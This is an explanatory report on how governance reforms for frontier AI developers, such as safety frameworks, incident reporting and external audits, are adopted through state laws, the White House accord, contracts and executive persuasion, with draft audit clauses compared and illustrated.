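# Getting AI lab governance reforms adopted: binding law or voluntary agreement

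## The reforms, who can adopt them, and what makes them binding

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI are the best-known American ones. Several US state laws count a company as a frontier developer once it trains a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. New York puts its heavier duties on large frontier developers, whose revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. A few people at such a company decide which dangerous abilities to test for, how much risk to accept, when to release a model and what to tell the public about it. A governance reform is a proposed change in how the company makes, checks or discloses those decisions.

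A reform can take effect because a law requires it, or because a company's executives, directors or trustees adopt it voluntarily. American opinion on which route is proper has changed considerably since 2023. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), OpenAI publicly advocated government licensing of powerful models that year. By 2026 the federal government was opposing state attempts to regulate powerful models, and six companies had signed a one-page voluntary pledge at the White House.

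### The families of reform

The most common reform is the safety framework, a document in which a company states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if a model has them. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is an example. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2023 version as a structure for evaluating and monitoring models that governed decisions about deployment but not earlier decisions about training. All nine texts that CSIS compared call for a framework of this kind, a risk assessment and measures to reduce the risks. They also call for companies to publish the framework, though companies may redact commercially sensitive passages.

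In an external audit, an outside body checks whether the company's safety controls exist and work as the company says. Illinois will require an audit every year from January 1, 2028, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this audit as a check on the developer's compliance with the act. An outside evaluation differs in that independent experts test the model itself. A company could pass a compliance audit without any outsider having tested its model, so anyone drafting a proposal needs to know which of the two they want.

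Incident reporting requires a developer to tell an authority when something has gone seriously wrong. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. New York's 72 hours start once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident occurred, so a company cannot wait for its own investigation to finish. Ordinary malfunctions and wrong answers do not have to be reported.

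Whistleblower protection shields people inside the company who report a danger. The Illinois law creates confidential reporting channels and protects employees who raise safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The value of such protection depends largely on whom it covers. A California Legislature analysis of SB 53, that state's frontier AI law, lists the removal of contractors from the protections among the bill's amendments.

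Board oversight gives directors ongoing responsibility for reviewing risk, instead of leaving it to the executives who are also responsible for launch dates. For example, the White House accord of September 2026 calls for an independent board committee that oversees safety controls and receives reports from internal teams and outside auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

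Limits on training or release go further than any of these because they take some decisions away from the company. The standard example is the "kill switch" in California's SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and CSIS found no such clause in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. CSIS concludes more broadly that the heaviest bills have failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice have become law. The pattern is real, but it rests on a handful of cases, and SB 1047 had passed both houses before the governor vetoed it. Governments do sometimes restrict release, even though such bills have failed. On June 12, 2026, the federal government used an export control directive to block non-US citizens from accessing two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable.

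### Who can adopt a reform, and by what act

Narayanan and colleagues sort proposals partly by who governs and how, and they point out that the body chosen to govern must be able to use the chosen method. Six kinds of body can adopt a reform of a frontier developer, each by a different act.

- Executives adopt a company policy. OpenAI's 2023 statement on frontier risk worked this way, handing tasks to named internal teams and to a Deployment Safety Board that it shared with Microsoft.
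- Directors pass a resolution. They can set up a risk committee, say, or forbid a release until that committee has seen the test results.
- Trustees act at one remove, through the directors they elect. Few companies have any. At Anthropic a body of financially disinterested trustees, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, elects a majority of the board.
- An attorney general, the chief law officer of a state, reaches a settlement. This takes leverage, such as a lawsuit or a transaction that the office could block. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained conditions on safety oversight from OpenAI in return for not opposing its restructuring.
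- A legislature passes a statute, as Illinois did with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026.
- A regulator issues a rule or a code, within powers that some statute has already given it. New York's new AI office, known as DIGIT, tells developers to file summaries of the risks from their internal use of models within 30 days of each quarter's end. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which spells out how a developer can meet its duties under the EU's AI Act, also belongs here.

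A president can direct federal agencies and invite companies to sign agreements, but to impose duties on a private company he generally needs a statute that already gives him the power, as export control law did in June 2026. That month's executive order on pre-release testing created only a voluntary arrangement, in which participating companies give the government early access to their models.

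Which body adopts a reform also determines how many companies it covers. A board resolution covers one company, while a statute covers every company above its threshold, including those whose executives would never have agreed to the reform.

### A scale of bindingness

Commitments can be ranked on a rough scale from weakest to strongest by asking who can change them, who can enforce them, and what happens to a company that breaks them. This is more useful than classifying each reform as either "voluntary" or "binding", as people in this field tend to do.

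| Step | Who can change it | Who can enforce it | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal practice | The team or executive in charge | Managers | Usually none, since outsiders rarely learn of it |
| Published policy | Executives, in some companies with the board's approval | Nobody directly; consumer-protection authorities if the company misled the public | Bad press, angry staff, possibly a deception case |
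| Joint pledge | Each company for itself | Nobody; the host government and other signatories can complain | Embarrassment |
| Contract or charter term | The parties together; for a charter, directors and shareholders by vote | The other party; for a charter, those shareholders whom the law allows to sue | Damages, a court order, or the end of the deal |
| Settlement | The company and the attorney general together, sometimes with a court | The attorney general | A court order, penalties, a revived case |
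| Statute with penalties | The legislature | An attorney general or regulator | Fines |
| License | The licensing authority, within its statute | The same authority | Loss of permission to train or release |

The lowest steps are weak because the company can change its mind without any outside body's consent. For example, OpenAI's 2023 statement assigned work on controlling very capable future systems to its Superalignment team. That team has since disbanded, and Narayanan and colleagues note that some other provisions of the statement no longer apply either.

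A joint pledge has more witnesses than one company's promise, but it is still voluntary. Seven companies made such a pledge at the White House in July 2023. AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, classes the document as enacted by a private-sector company, which fairly describes its legal weight. Twenty companies signed a later pledge, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024. CSIS counts the Seoul text among the lightest of the nine it compared and reads this as a preference for flexibility, not necessarily a wish to do less about safety. That may be so, but an outsider cannot tell from the text which motive produced it. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the September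 2026 accord, which President Trump called morally binding. It is no more legally binding than the 2023 and 2024 pledges, because it created no new regulatory requirement.

Contracts and charters vary more than any other step in how binding they are. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release. The strength of such an agreement depends largely on how easily a party can leave it. A charter term is harder to undo, but there may be very few people who can enforce it. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns with a stated public purpose. In a privately held company of this type, only shareholders with at least 2 percent of the stock can sue over that balance, so members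 of the public cannot sue if they think the directors have neglected the purpose.

A binding statute can still carry small penalties. New York's attorney general may seek up to $1 million for a large frontier developer's first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For the smallest company in that category, with revenue just over $500 million, a $1 million penalty is about 0.2 percent of annual revenue, and the share is many times smaller for the leading developers. California's legislators cut the maximum penalty in SB 53 from $10 million to $1 million while the bill was under debate. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A statute's effect also depends on whether officials enforce it. New York's act gives private citizens no right to sue under it, which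 leaves enforcement to the state. The attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit in November 2026.

The scale therefore ranks kinds of obligation, and a well-drafted contract with a large customer may influence a company more than a statute with a small fine. It also leaves out how demanding the content of an obligation is. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) covers the laws, guidance and strategies of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, and codes each provision on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty addressed at least three of those four areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law, and no jurisdiction outside the EU placed a binding duty to evaluate on the company that builds the model.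 Someone who read only the documents' headings would therefore wrongly conclude that most of these jurisdictions had already adopted the reforms. This is a working paper and its dataset is still being revised, but coding errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap between the areas addressed and the duties that are binding.

The United States does not require developers to get permission before releasing a model. New York's registration requirement comes closest, but developers register by filing a disclosure statement. The penalty for certain missing or false filings is $1,000 a day.

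### How a law can bind a company to its own policy

A reform can be both voluntary and legally binding. Suppose a large developer chooses to write in its safety framework that outside experts will test every new model for help with biological weapons before release, though no law dictates that commitment. In New York, skipping the test could become a violation on January 1, 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect, because the act penalizes a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework. Until then, it would be a broken promise. California's SB 53, the *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, likewise requires a large developer to "write, implement" and publish a framework.

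The company may delete the sentence about outside experts from its framework, but it must publish any material change, with its justification, within 30 days. It also cannot drop the subject of outside evaluation, because the New York act requires every framework to address risk assessment, mitigation, deployment decisions, third-party evaluation, the security of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), incident response and internal governance. The company largely decides what to say about each topic.

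Under this arrangement, a reformer who persuades executives to put a precise promise into the framework creates a duty that a state can enforce, without having to persuade legislators. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to make promises vague, because a vague promise is hard to break. Which effect is stronger will depend on how closely regulators and auditors read the frameworks, and New York's act has not yet taken effect.

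The EU combines the elements in the opposite order, with its AI Act imposing the duties and a voluntary code of practice offering one way to meet them. A developer that declines to sign the code must still show by other means that it complies with the Act. Another option is codification, which means writing an existing company practice into law. The September 2026 accord leaves this option open, stating only that it may make sense "over time" to turn its commitments into law.

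### The position in December 2026

Congress has not passed a statute on frontier models. The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still under revision in November, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). An important point in dispute is preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same matter. The three state laws follow the same core regulatory template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They differ mainly in deadlines and audits.

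| Instrument | Status | Main content for large developers | Kind of force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Statute with penalties |
| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents within 72 hours; register with the state | Statute with penalties |
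| Illinois, SB 315 | Takes effect January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours; protect whistleblowers; undergo annual outside audits | Statute |
| EU, AI Act | Duties on general-purpose models since August 2025; Commission fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; secure the model | Statute with penalties, plus a voluntary code |
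| US federal frontier statute | None; FRONTIER Act under revision | None | None |
| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026 by six companies | Internal controls; an internal checking team; an external auditor; a board committee | Joint pledge |

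## Writing the reform so that it can be adopted: external audits as a worked example

The Illinois act and the White House accord both call for an outside auditor, but the Illinois audit clause is much more detailed. It fills more than two pages of the bill, with rules on who may audit, what the auditor may see and when the company must publish the findings. The accord's commitment is one sentence long, and a company could meet it with an audit that falls well short of the Illinois requirements.

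Anyone drafting a reform of this kind has to decide how much to specify in the text and how much to leave to those who will carry it out. Seven issues come up every time.

- Whom the duty covers. A law needs a threshold that a court can apply, such as revenue or training compute. A company policy covers only the company that adopts it.
- What triggers the duty. This can be a date, a new model, an incident or growth past a threshold. Without a trigger, a company can postpone the work indefinitely and still claim that it intends to comply.
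- What the company must do, and how often. For an audit, this includes the yardstick: the auditor has to compare the company's conduct with something.
- What access the checker gets. Documents alone support a much weaker conclusion than documents, interviews with staff and the systems themselves.
- Who appoints and pays the checker, and who can dismiss it.
- Who sees the result, and how much of it the company may black out first.
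- What follows a bad result. The possibilities range from a discussion at the next board meeting to a fine or a halted release.

A drafter may leave one of these blank on purpose, because executives will sign a short text sooner than a long one and legislators often prefer to let a regulator work out technical detail. But if the text does not say who will fill in the blank later, the company does so by default.

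### What the White House accord leaves open

The accord commits each signatory to four layers of control, whose wording Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes at length. The first is a set of internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. These controls must cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and must keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways. The second is an internal team that checks that the controls work and that problems are fixed. In the third, the company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", who assesses the same controls. The fourth is the independent board committee, which must also ensure that the company deals with what the internal team and external assessor find.

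The phrase "auditor or evaluator" lets a company choose either one. The accord has both assess the company's controls, so it does not clearly require an outsider to test what a model can do.

The larger gaps concern the auditor. National Law Review points out that the accord contains no qualifications for auditors, no standard of independence, no testing methods and no requirement to publish the results. The government does not choose or approve the auditors. The board committee has to see that problems get fixed, but the accord has no rule for what the committee must do when an auditor reports a serious one.

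Two companies could therefore keep the same promise in very different ways. One might give a consultant two weeks with its written cybersecurity procedures, while the other might give a team of specialists several months with its staff and test data. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes this objection and adds that the firm that designed a company's controls might also audit them. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, so stricter rules on who may audit would probably benefit her business. But the gaps are real, and National Law Review lists much the same ones.

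### The Illinois audit clause

SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, is the most detailed of the recent American texts. The version the Senate passed, which may differ in places from the final act, requires large frontier developers to hire an auditor every year. The requirement begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later.

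The auditor's main task is to determine whether the company has "substantially complied" with the act's section on safety frameworks. That section requires the company to write, publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, to publish a report with each new frontier model, to send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and to make no materially false statements about its compliance. An auditor can therefore report a company for breaking its own framework or leaving out one of the ten topics, but not for having a framework that covers every topic and promises very little.

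Timing is also a problem. According to National Law Review, the Illinois duty to publish a framework begins on the same day as the audit duty. Auditors in early 2028 would therefore have almost no record of compliance with Illinois law to examine, although large developers will by then have spent two years following the frameworks that California requires.

The clause requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. A general auditing firm could meet this requirement by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may hold a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the findings. But the developer still chooses the auditor, and the clause places no limits on switching auditors the following year.

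The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company has published under the act. "Materials" clearly covers documents, but a company might dispute whether it covers interviews with engineers or direct use of a model. The company may also require auditors to read sensitive material on its premises, and it may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are reasonable because a leak of a frontier developer's security arrangements could be dangerous, but a company could also use them to slow an auditor down.

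The auditor's report must list and explain any material deviations, assess the company's internal controls and describe the audit's methods. It must also disclose conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

It is less clear how much of the report the state sees. The Senate's version has the company send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency, and lets it keep those redactions even when officials ask for access. National Law Review's summary of the signed act has the full report going to both offices. Anyone who plans to copy the clause should check the final wording, because an attorney general who sees only what the company has chosen to disclose will find it hard to build a case. California's vetoed SB 1047 was clearer, since it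 would have given the attorney general the unredacted report on request, according to the California Legislature.

A bad report has no automatic consequence under the audit clause. The auditor recommends improvements, but the clause does not require the company to make them. The pressure to improve comes from the act's general penalties, which Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* puts at up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, as in New York. Only the attorney general can seek them. An adverse audit would give that office good reason to investigate, but the office would still have to decide to bring a case and then prove the violation.

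A developer may also meet its Illinois duties by complying with a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state agency has designated. The federal text must require incident reporting and independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those in Illinois. A similar provision would be useful to anyone drafting a state bill while Congress is considering a federal one, because it spares companies two audits on the same subject without accepting a weak federal standard.

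### California's rules for auditors, and where they came from

California regulates the auditors but does not require any developer to hire one. Governor Newsom signed two bills on the subject, SB 813 and AB 1405, on September 9, 2026.

According to a law-firm summary on Mondaq, AB 1405 forbids anyone in California to sell or carry out certain AI audits from January 1, 2029 without first registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The rule applies to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A registered auditor may not review its own earlier work or take on an audit if it has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It also may not assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Its reports must describe the audit's scope and limits and the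 remedies for any deficiencies, and the auditor must keep these reports for at least ten years. The agency can deregister an auditor that breaks the rules.

SB 813 adds a higher, optional tier. A private auditor that demonstrates expertise in assessing AI risks can apply for government designation as an independent verification organization, which checks AI developers. Once designated, it must report annually to the agency and the legislature on its methods and on any funding sources that bear on its independence.

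This arrangement resembles one that Dean Ball proposed in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Under his proposal, government would authorize private bodies to certify frontier developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would have to meet a heightened standard of care, and in return they would be protected from tort liability (lawsuits for damages) when customers misused their models. Ball argued that a central regulator would adapt too slowly to such a fast-changing technology, and that several competing private bodies could try out different methods. He also wanted oversight to apply to companies rather than individual models, because any threshold set at today's frontier will eventually catch much smaller firms.

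SB 813 kept the private bodies, the government's power to designate them and the voluntary participation from Ball's proposal, but not the liability shield. If a criminal used a model to defraud someone and the victim sued the developer, certification would protect the developer from that claim under Ball's proposal. Under SB 813, the fact that the developer had an audit "is relevant to, but not conclusive of" the lawsuit, so the court may consider the audit and the victim may still win.

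That is fairer to victims, but it gives developers much less reason to volunteer. They would have to pay for an audit without knowing how much it would help them in court, because nobody yet knows how judges will read the phrase. An audit that listed problems the company had never fixed might even help the victim's lawyers. So I would be cautious about expecting many voluntary audits under SB 813 unless customers, insurers or investors start asking for them.

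Governor Newsom has since brought some of the framework's deadlines forward by about a year, through Executive Order N-9-26 of September 18, 2026. The agency must now publish its criteria for verification organizations by May 1, 2027. Mondaq's summary gives both May 1 and December 1, 2027 as the date the auditor register opens. The order also called for expert recommendations by November 16, 2026 on stronger measures, including placing verification organizations inside frontier developers and having them verify the companies' safety frameworks and risk assessments.

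Virginia is at an earlier stage. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of such auditors. In *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the Transparency Coalition says it expects legislators to consider a bill in early 2027. The coalition is an advocacy group that contributed to the Illinois bill and testified on the California ones.

### The House draft and the four texts compared

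In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of a federal AI law with a stricter audit clause than the one in Illinois. The draft would require large frontier developers to hire licensed independent auditors every six months to check compliance with their safety plans, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). The auditors would have full access to records, personnel and systems, which removes the doubt about "materials" in the Illinois clause. Companies that failed to comply could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The audit requirement would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. The FRONTIER Act, which the same two members introduced in July, also provides for independent audits.

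| Element | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 and AB 1405 | June 2026 House draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Six signatories | Large frontier developers | Auditors; developers only if they choose an audit | Large frontier developers |
| Trigger | Blank | January 1, 2028, or 90 days after qualifying | Blank; the developer decides | Not reported |
| Task and frequency | Assess whether controls work; frequency blank | Check compliance with the act's framework section, every year | Required contents for each report; frequency blank | Check compliance with the safety plan, every six months |
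| Access | Blank | All materials reasonably necessary, under the company's security rules | Not reported | Records, personnel and systems |
| Who appoints and pays | The company; independence rules blank | The company; no financial ties, no fee that depends on findings | The company; registered auditor, conflict-of-interest rules | The company; licensed auditor |
| Who sees the result | Board committee; publication blank | The public and the state, with redactions | Not reported | Not reported |
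| What follows a bad result | Committee ensures a remedy; penalty blank | Recommendations; penalties if the attorney general proves a violation | Report lists remedies; a court may consider the audit | Penalties for noncompliance |

"Not reported" marks points on which Mondaq or Broadband Breakfast gives no detail, though the legal text may well do so. The company picks its own auditor in all four columns. Under the accord, the Illinois clause and the California laws, a company can also release a model while an auditor's objections are unresolved.

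### One audit duty, drafted twice

The two clauses below are illustrations. Both create an annual audit of whether a developer follows its safety framework. The first could go into a company's framework:

> From April 1, 2027, the Company will retain an outside auditor once every 12 months to examine whether it has followed this framework. The board's Safety Committee, whose members are all independent directors, will choose the auditor and set its fee, and only the Committee may dismiss it. The auditor must have no financial interest in the Company and must not have designed any control that it examines. The Chief Safety Officer will give the auditor all relevant records, including those on models in internal use, and let it interview any employee it chooses. The auditor will send its full report to the Committee and to management on the same day. The Company will publish the conclusions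 and every material deviation within 30 days. After a material deviation, the Company will release no new frontier model until the auditor confirms that the Company has corrected the deviation. Only the board may amend this clause, and the Company will publish any amendment 30 days before it takes effect.

The second could go into a state bill:

> (a) Within 90 days of first qualifying as a large frontier developer, and every 12 months after that, a developer shall retain a registered auditor to determine whether it has complied with its published framework and with this Act.
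>
> (b) An auditor shall have no financial interest in the developer, shall not review its own work, and shall not accept a fee that depends on its findings. A developer that replaces its auditor shall notify the Attorney General of the reasons.
>
> (c) The developer shall give the auditor access to all records, personnel and systems reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may impose security rules, but not rules that prevent the auditor from reaching a conclusion.
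>
> (d) The auditor shall send its unredacted report to the developer and the Attorney General on the same day. The developer shall publish a copy within 30 days and give a reason for each redaction. The unredacted report is exempt from public records requests.
>
> (e) The developer shall correct any material deviation within 90 days of the report.
>
> (f) The Attorney General may seek a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation of this section and up to $3 million for each later one. An auditor's finding is evidence of a violation but does not establish one.

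The bill has to define which companies it covers, while the company clause applies to "the Company" and needs no threshold. The bill's definition of a large frontier developer should include affiliates' revenue, as the Illinois definition does, so that a company cannot avoid coverage by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary. The bill also gives companies that newly cross the threshold 90 days, since this can happen at any time of year.

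The rules on appointment differ because the bill has to work for companies with weak boards. A company that already has a committee of independent directors can give that committee control over the auditor. A legislature cannot assume that every developer has one, so the bill relies on registration, conflict rules and a notice to the attorney general when a developer changes auditors. It also limits the security rules that a developer may impose, because executives who have chosen to have an audit are less likely to obstruct it than executives who have had one forced on them.

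Only the bill sends the full report to the attorney general. A company could volunteer to do the same, but its lawyers would probably object that the attorney general might use the report against it. They might also worry that journalists could obtain it through a public records request. A company can't change public records law, but a statute can exempt the report, as Illinois does.

The company clause has the stricter consequence, because it stops new releases until the company has corrected the problem. Executives can hold back their own product without anyone's permission, but a bill with the same rule would limit releases, and that kind of measure has had the most trouble becoming law. The bill therefore uses a deadline and a fine. It also doesn't treat an auditor's finding as a legal violation in itself, since a private firm should not have the power to decide that its client broke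 the law.

The company clause needs its last sentence because the company could otherwise drop the whole commitment quietly. Thirty days' notice gives employees, customers and reporters time to object, though the company can still drop the commitment. The bill needs no such sentence because only the legislature can amend it.

### Objections to mandatory audits, and the replies

The Illinois audit requirement met pushback during debate on the bill, as PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reported. Drafters should address three objections to audits of this kind.

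One is that there are too few qualified auditors. Desai explains that the shortage is hard to fix quickly because technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might exploit them, while assurance professionals know how to examine controls and evidence, and neither background qualifies someone to assess everything. Independence rules shrink the pool further. An outside group that helped a developer build its safety tests may be among the few that understand them, but under California's rule it could not audit its own work.

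But few audits would be needed. If all six signatories of the accord came under the Illinois law, auditors would have to complete six audits a year, or twelve if audits were due every six months, as in the House draft. Mixed teams could supply both kinds of expertise, and the Illinois competence rule allows for them. The delay until 2028 also gives audit firms time to recruit. The shortage is a good argument for a later start date and against six-monthly audits at first, but a weak one against requiring audits at all, because firms have little reason to train auditors if nobody has to buy audits.

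The objection that companies will pay their own auditors is harder to answer. The Transparency Coalition compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which stake their reputations on the books they approve, and cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's. But this example supports the objection at least as well as the reply, because Andersen approved the books even though its reputation was at stake.

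The Illinois ban on fees that depend on findings removes the crudest pressure on auditors, but they still hope to be rehired the next year, which may matter more when there are only a handful of possible clients. Ball's system of competing private bodies carries a similar risk, since developers might choose the most lenient one. He acknowledges the danger of a "race to the bottom" and includes safeguards. A drafter can reduce the pressure by having independent directors appoint the auditor, fixing a term of several years, or requiring the company to explain any change of auditor. Having a public body assign the auditor would go further, but would require officials who can choose well.

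Finally, there is no agreed standard to audit against. The Transparency Coalition describes the federal National Institute of Standards and Technology's AI Risk Management Framework as the only generally recognized framework of its kind. The framework is voluntary, and the institute is revising it. Illinois tells auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but those standards are much better developed for financial accounts than for frontier models.

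The Illinois clause partly avoids the problem by using the company's own framework as the standard. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised without first deciding which tests every company should run. National Law Review similarly defends the accord's general approach, arguing that a requirement for effective controls and independent testing may stay useful longer than detailed technical rules. Judging companies by their own frameworks gives them one more reason to keep those frameworks vague, so a drafter who chooses this standard should also require specific commitments, such as named tests and the results that would delay a release.

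A standard for the audit itself would also help, because audits vary widely in depth. In a 2026 proposal for frontier AI auditing, Miles Brundage and co-authors define four levels of assurance, ranging from audits of a system over a limited period to continuous verification designed to hold up even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. Naming a level in a clause would show readers how much confidence the result deserves and settle much of the argument about access and frequency in advance. But higher levels require more access, so a company that would accept the lowest level may well refuse the highest.

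### What the signatories have done since September

For two months the accord had no deadlines. On December 3, 2026, members of the administration's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on some. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, reports that the deadlines cover four central goals. SpaceX attended the meeting in place of xAI.

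According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026. By that date, the companies are also to announce a process for putting internal controls in place. They committed to having minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, and "will aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance with the accord.

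These dates give the accord the trigger it lacked, but they are still voluntary, and the commitment on board committees is only an aim. The deadlines are also in an awkward order, because companies are due to hire their auditors a month before they are due to settle the minimum standards for the controls those auditors will assess. Reuters reported no agreed rules on the auditors' independence, their access or the publication of their findings.

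Those terms will instead go into the contract between each company and its auditor. A reformer who wants staff interviews, a published report or a ban on auditors auditing their own work can ask for them there, without waiting for the six signatories to renegotiate the accord. The reformer will need to persuade the executives who approve the contract and any board committee set up to receive the auditor's report.

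## Persuading a company's executives

A reform can take effect quickly once a company's executives agree to it. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, committed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) to hosting embedded evaluators at the company. These are outside assessors who work inside a company with continuing access to its models and staff. By October 15 the first six had office space at Anthropic. Much of the argument in those five weeks was about what they could publish.

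### Making the request

The person who can announce a reform often doesn't settle its terms, so a reformer has to persuade both whoever can publicly commit the company and whoever will write the contract, most likely lawyers and security staff. Amodei, for example, had said that evaluators should publish their key findings without editorial control by the company. Yet as recently as October 5, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over publication, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions.

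A short trial can settle doubts about whether the reform is workable. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, published a pilot review of one Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing a chapter of the next. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access afterwards. Trials also expose unforeseen problems. When two safety nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated a serious incident at OpenAI in 2026, they planned to spend two days there. They needed six days over three visits, and they received a more complete set of records only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. A trial needs an end date and a named person who will then decide whether to continue, or it may become a substitute for the reform.

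The request should state the burdens it would place on the company, including delay. Evaluators' fees may be the smallest of these. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, though companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Executives worry more about trade secrets. Reuters reported that the precautions under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two developers at the same time.

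Suppose a reformer asks for 40 one-hour interviews and for access to each finished model ten working days before release. The interviews would take one working week of staff time in total, which a large company would hardly notice. Waiting ten days could hurt the company if a rival is about to release a similar model, unless the evaluators can work while the company finishes its own tests. An executive can negotiate over numbers like these much more easily than over a general request for "meaningful access".

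A first adopter also needs some assurance that rivals will follow. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford describes the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every company would be better off if all were careful, but each can gain by cutting corners while the others are careful. A company can limit its risk by adopting a reform for one year and renewing it only if competitors have matched it. It could also promise to act once two rivals do, but then every company might wait for the others. Amodei committed Anthropic without conditions and called on governments to require the same of other developers.

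Executives are more likely to adopt reforms when they need something to announce, for instance after an accident or before an international summit. Reformers can't choose when an accident will happen, so it helps to have a finished proposal ready.

### Where the pressure comes from

Employees have direct influence over executives because skilled researchers are scarce and can go to a competitor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when someone joins Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few recruits have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, is describing his own company's influence, and he doesn't name the practices. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the method but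 suspects that some candidates cite safety practices because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care.

Employees can also protest, but winning a policy this way may not give them lasting power over it. In 2018 Google's staff protested against Project Maven, a military contract, and Google promised not to develop AI for weapons or surveillance. Wildeford reports that Google later dismissed employees who protested against a contract with Israel, and that it withdrew the 2018 promise in 2025, citing competition.

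Customers can make a safety practice a condition of buying, and Amodei says they sometimes influence companies much as recruits do. Investors may want fewer lawsuits and unpleasant surprises, but they also want growth. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive called for slower progress.

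Insurers could influence executives through the price of liability cover. Wildeford explains that a court deciding whether a company was negligent often looks at what similar companies do. If most developers run a certain safety test, a developer that skips it is more likely to lose a lawsuit, so an insurer could charge it more. This is mostly theoretical so far, since neither customers nor insurers played a visible part in the three adoptions described below.

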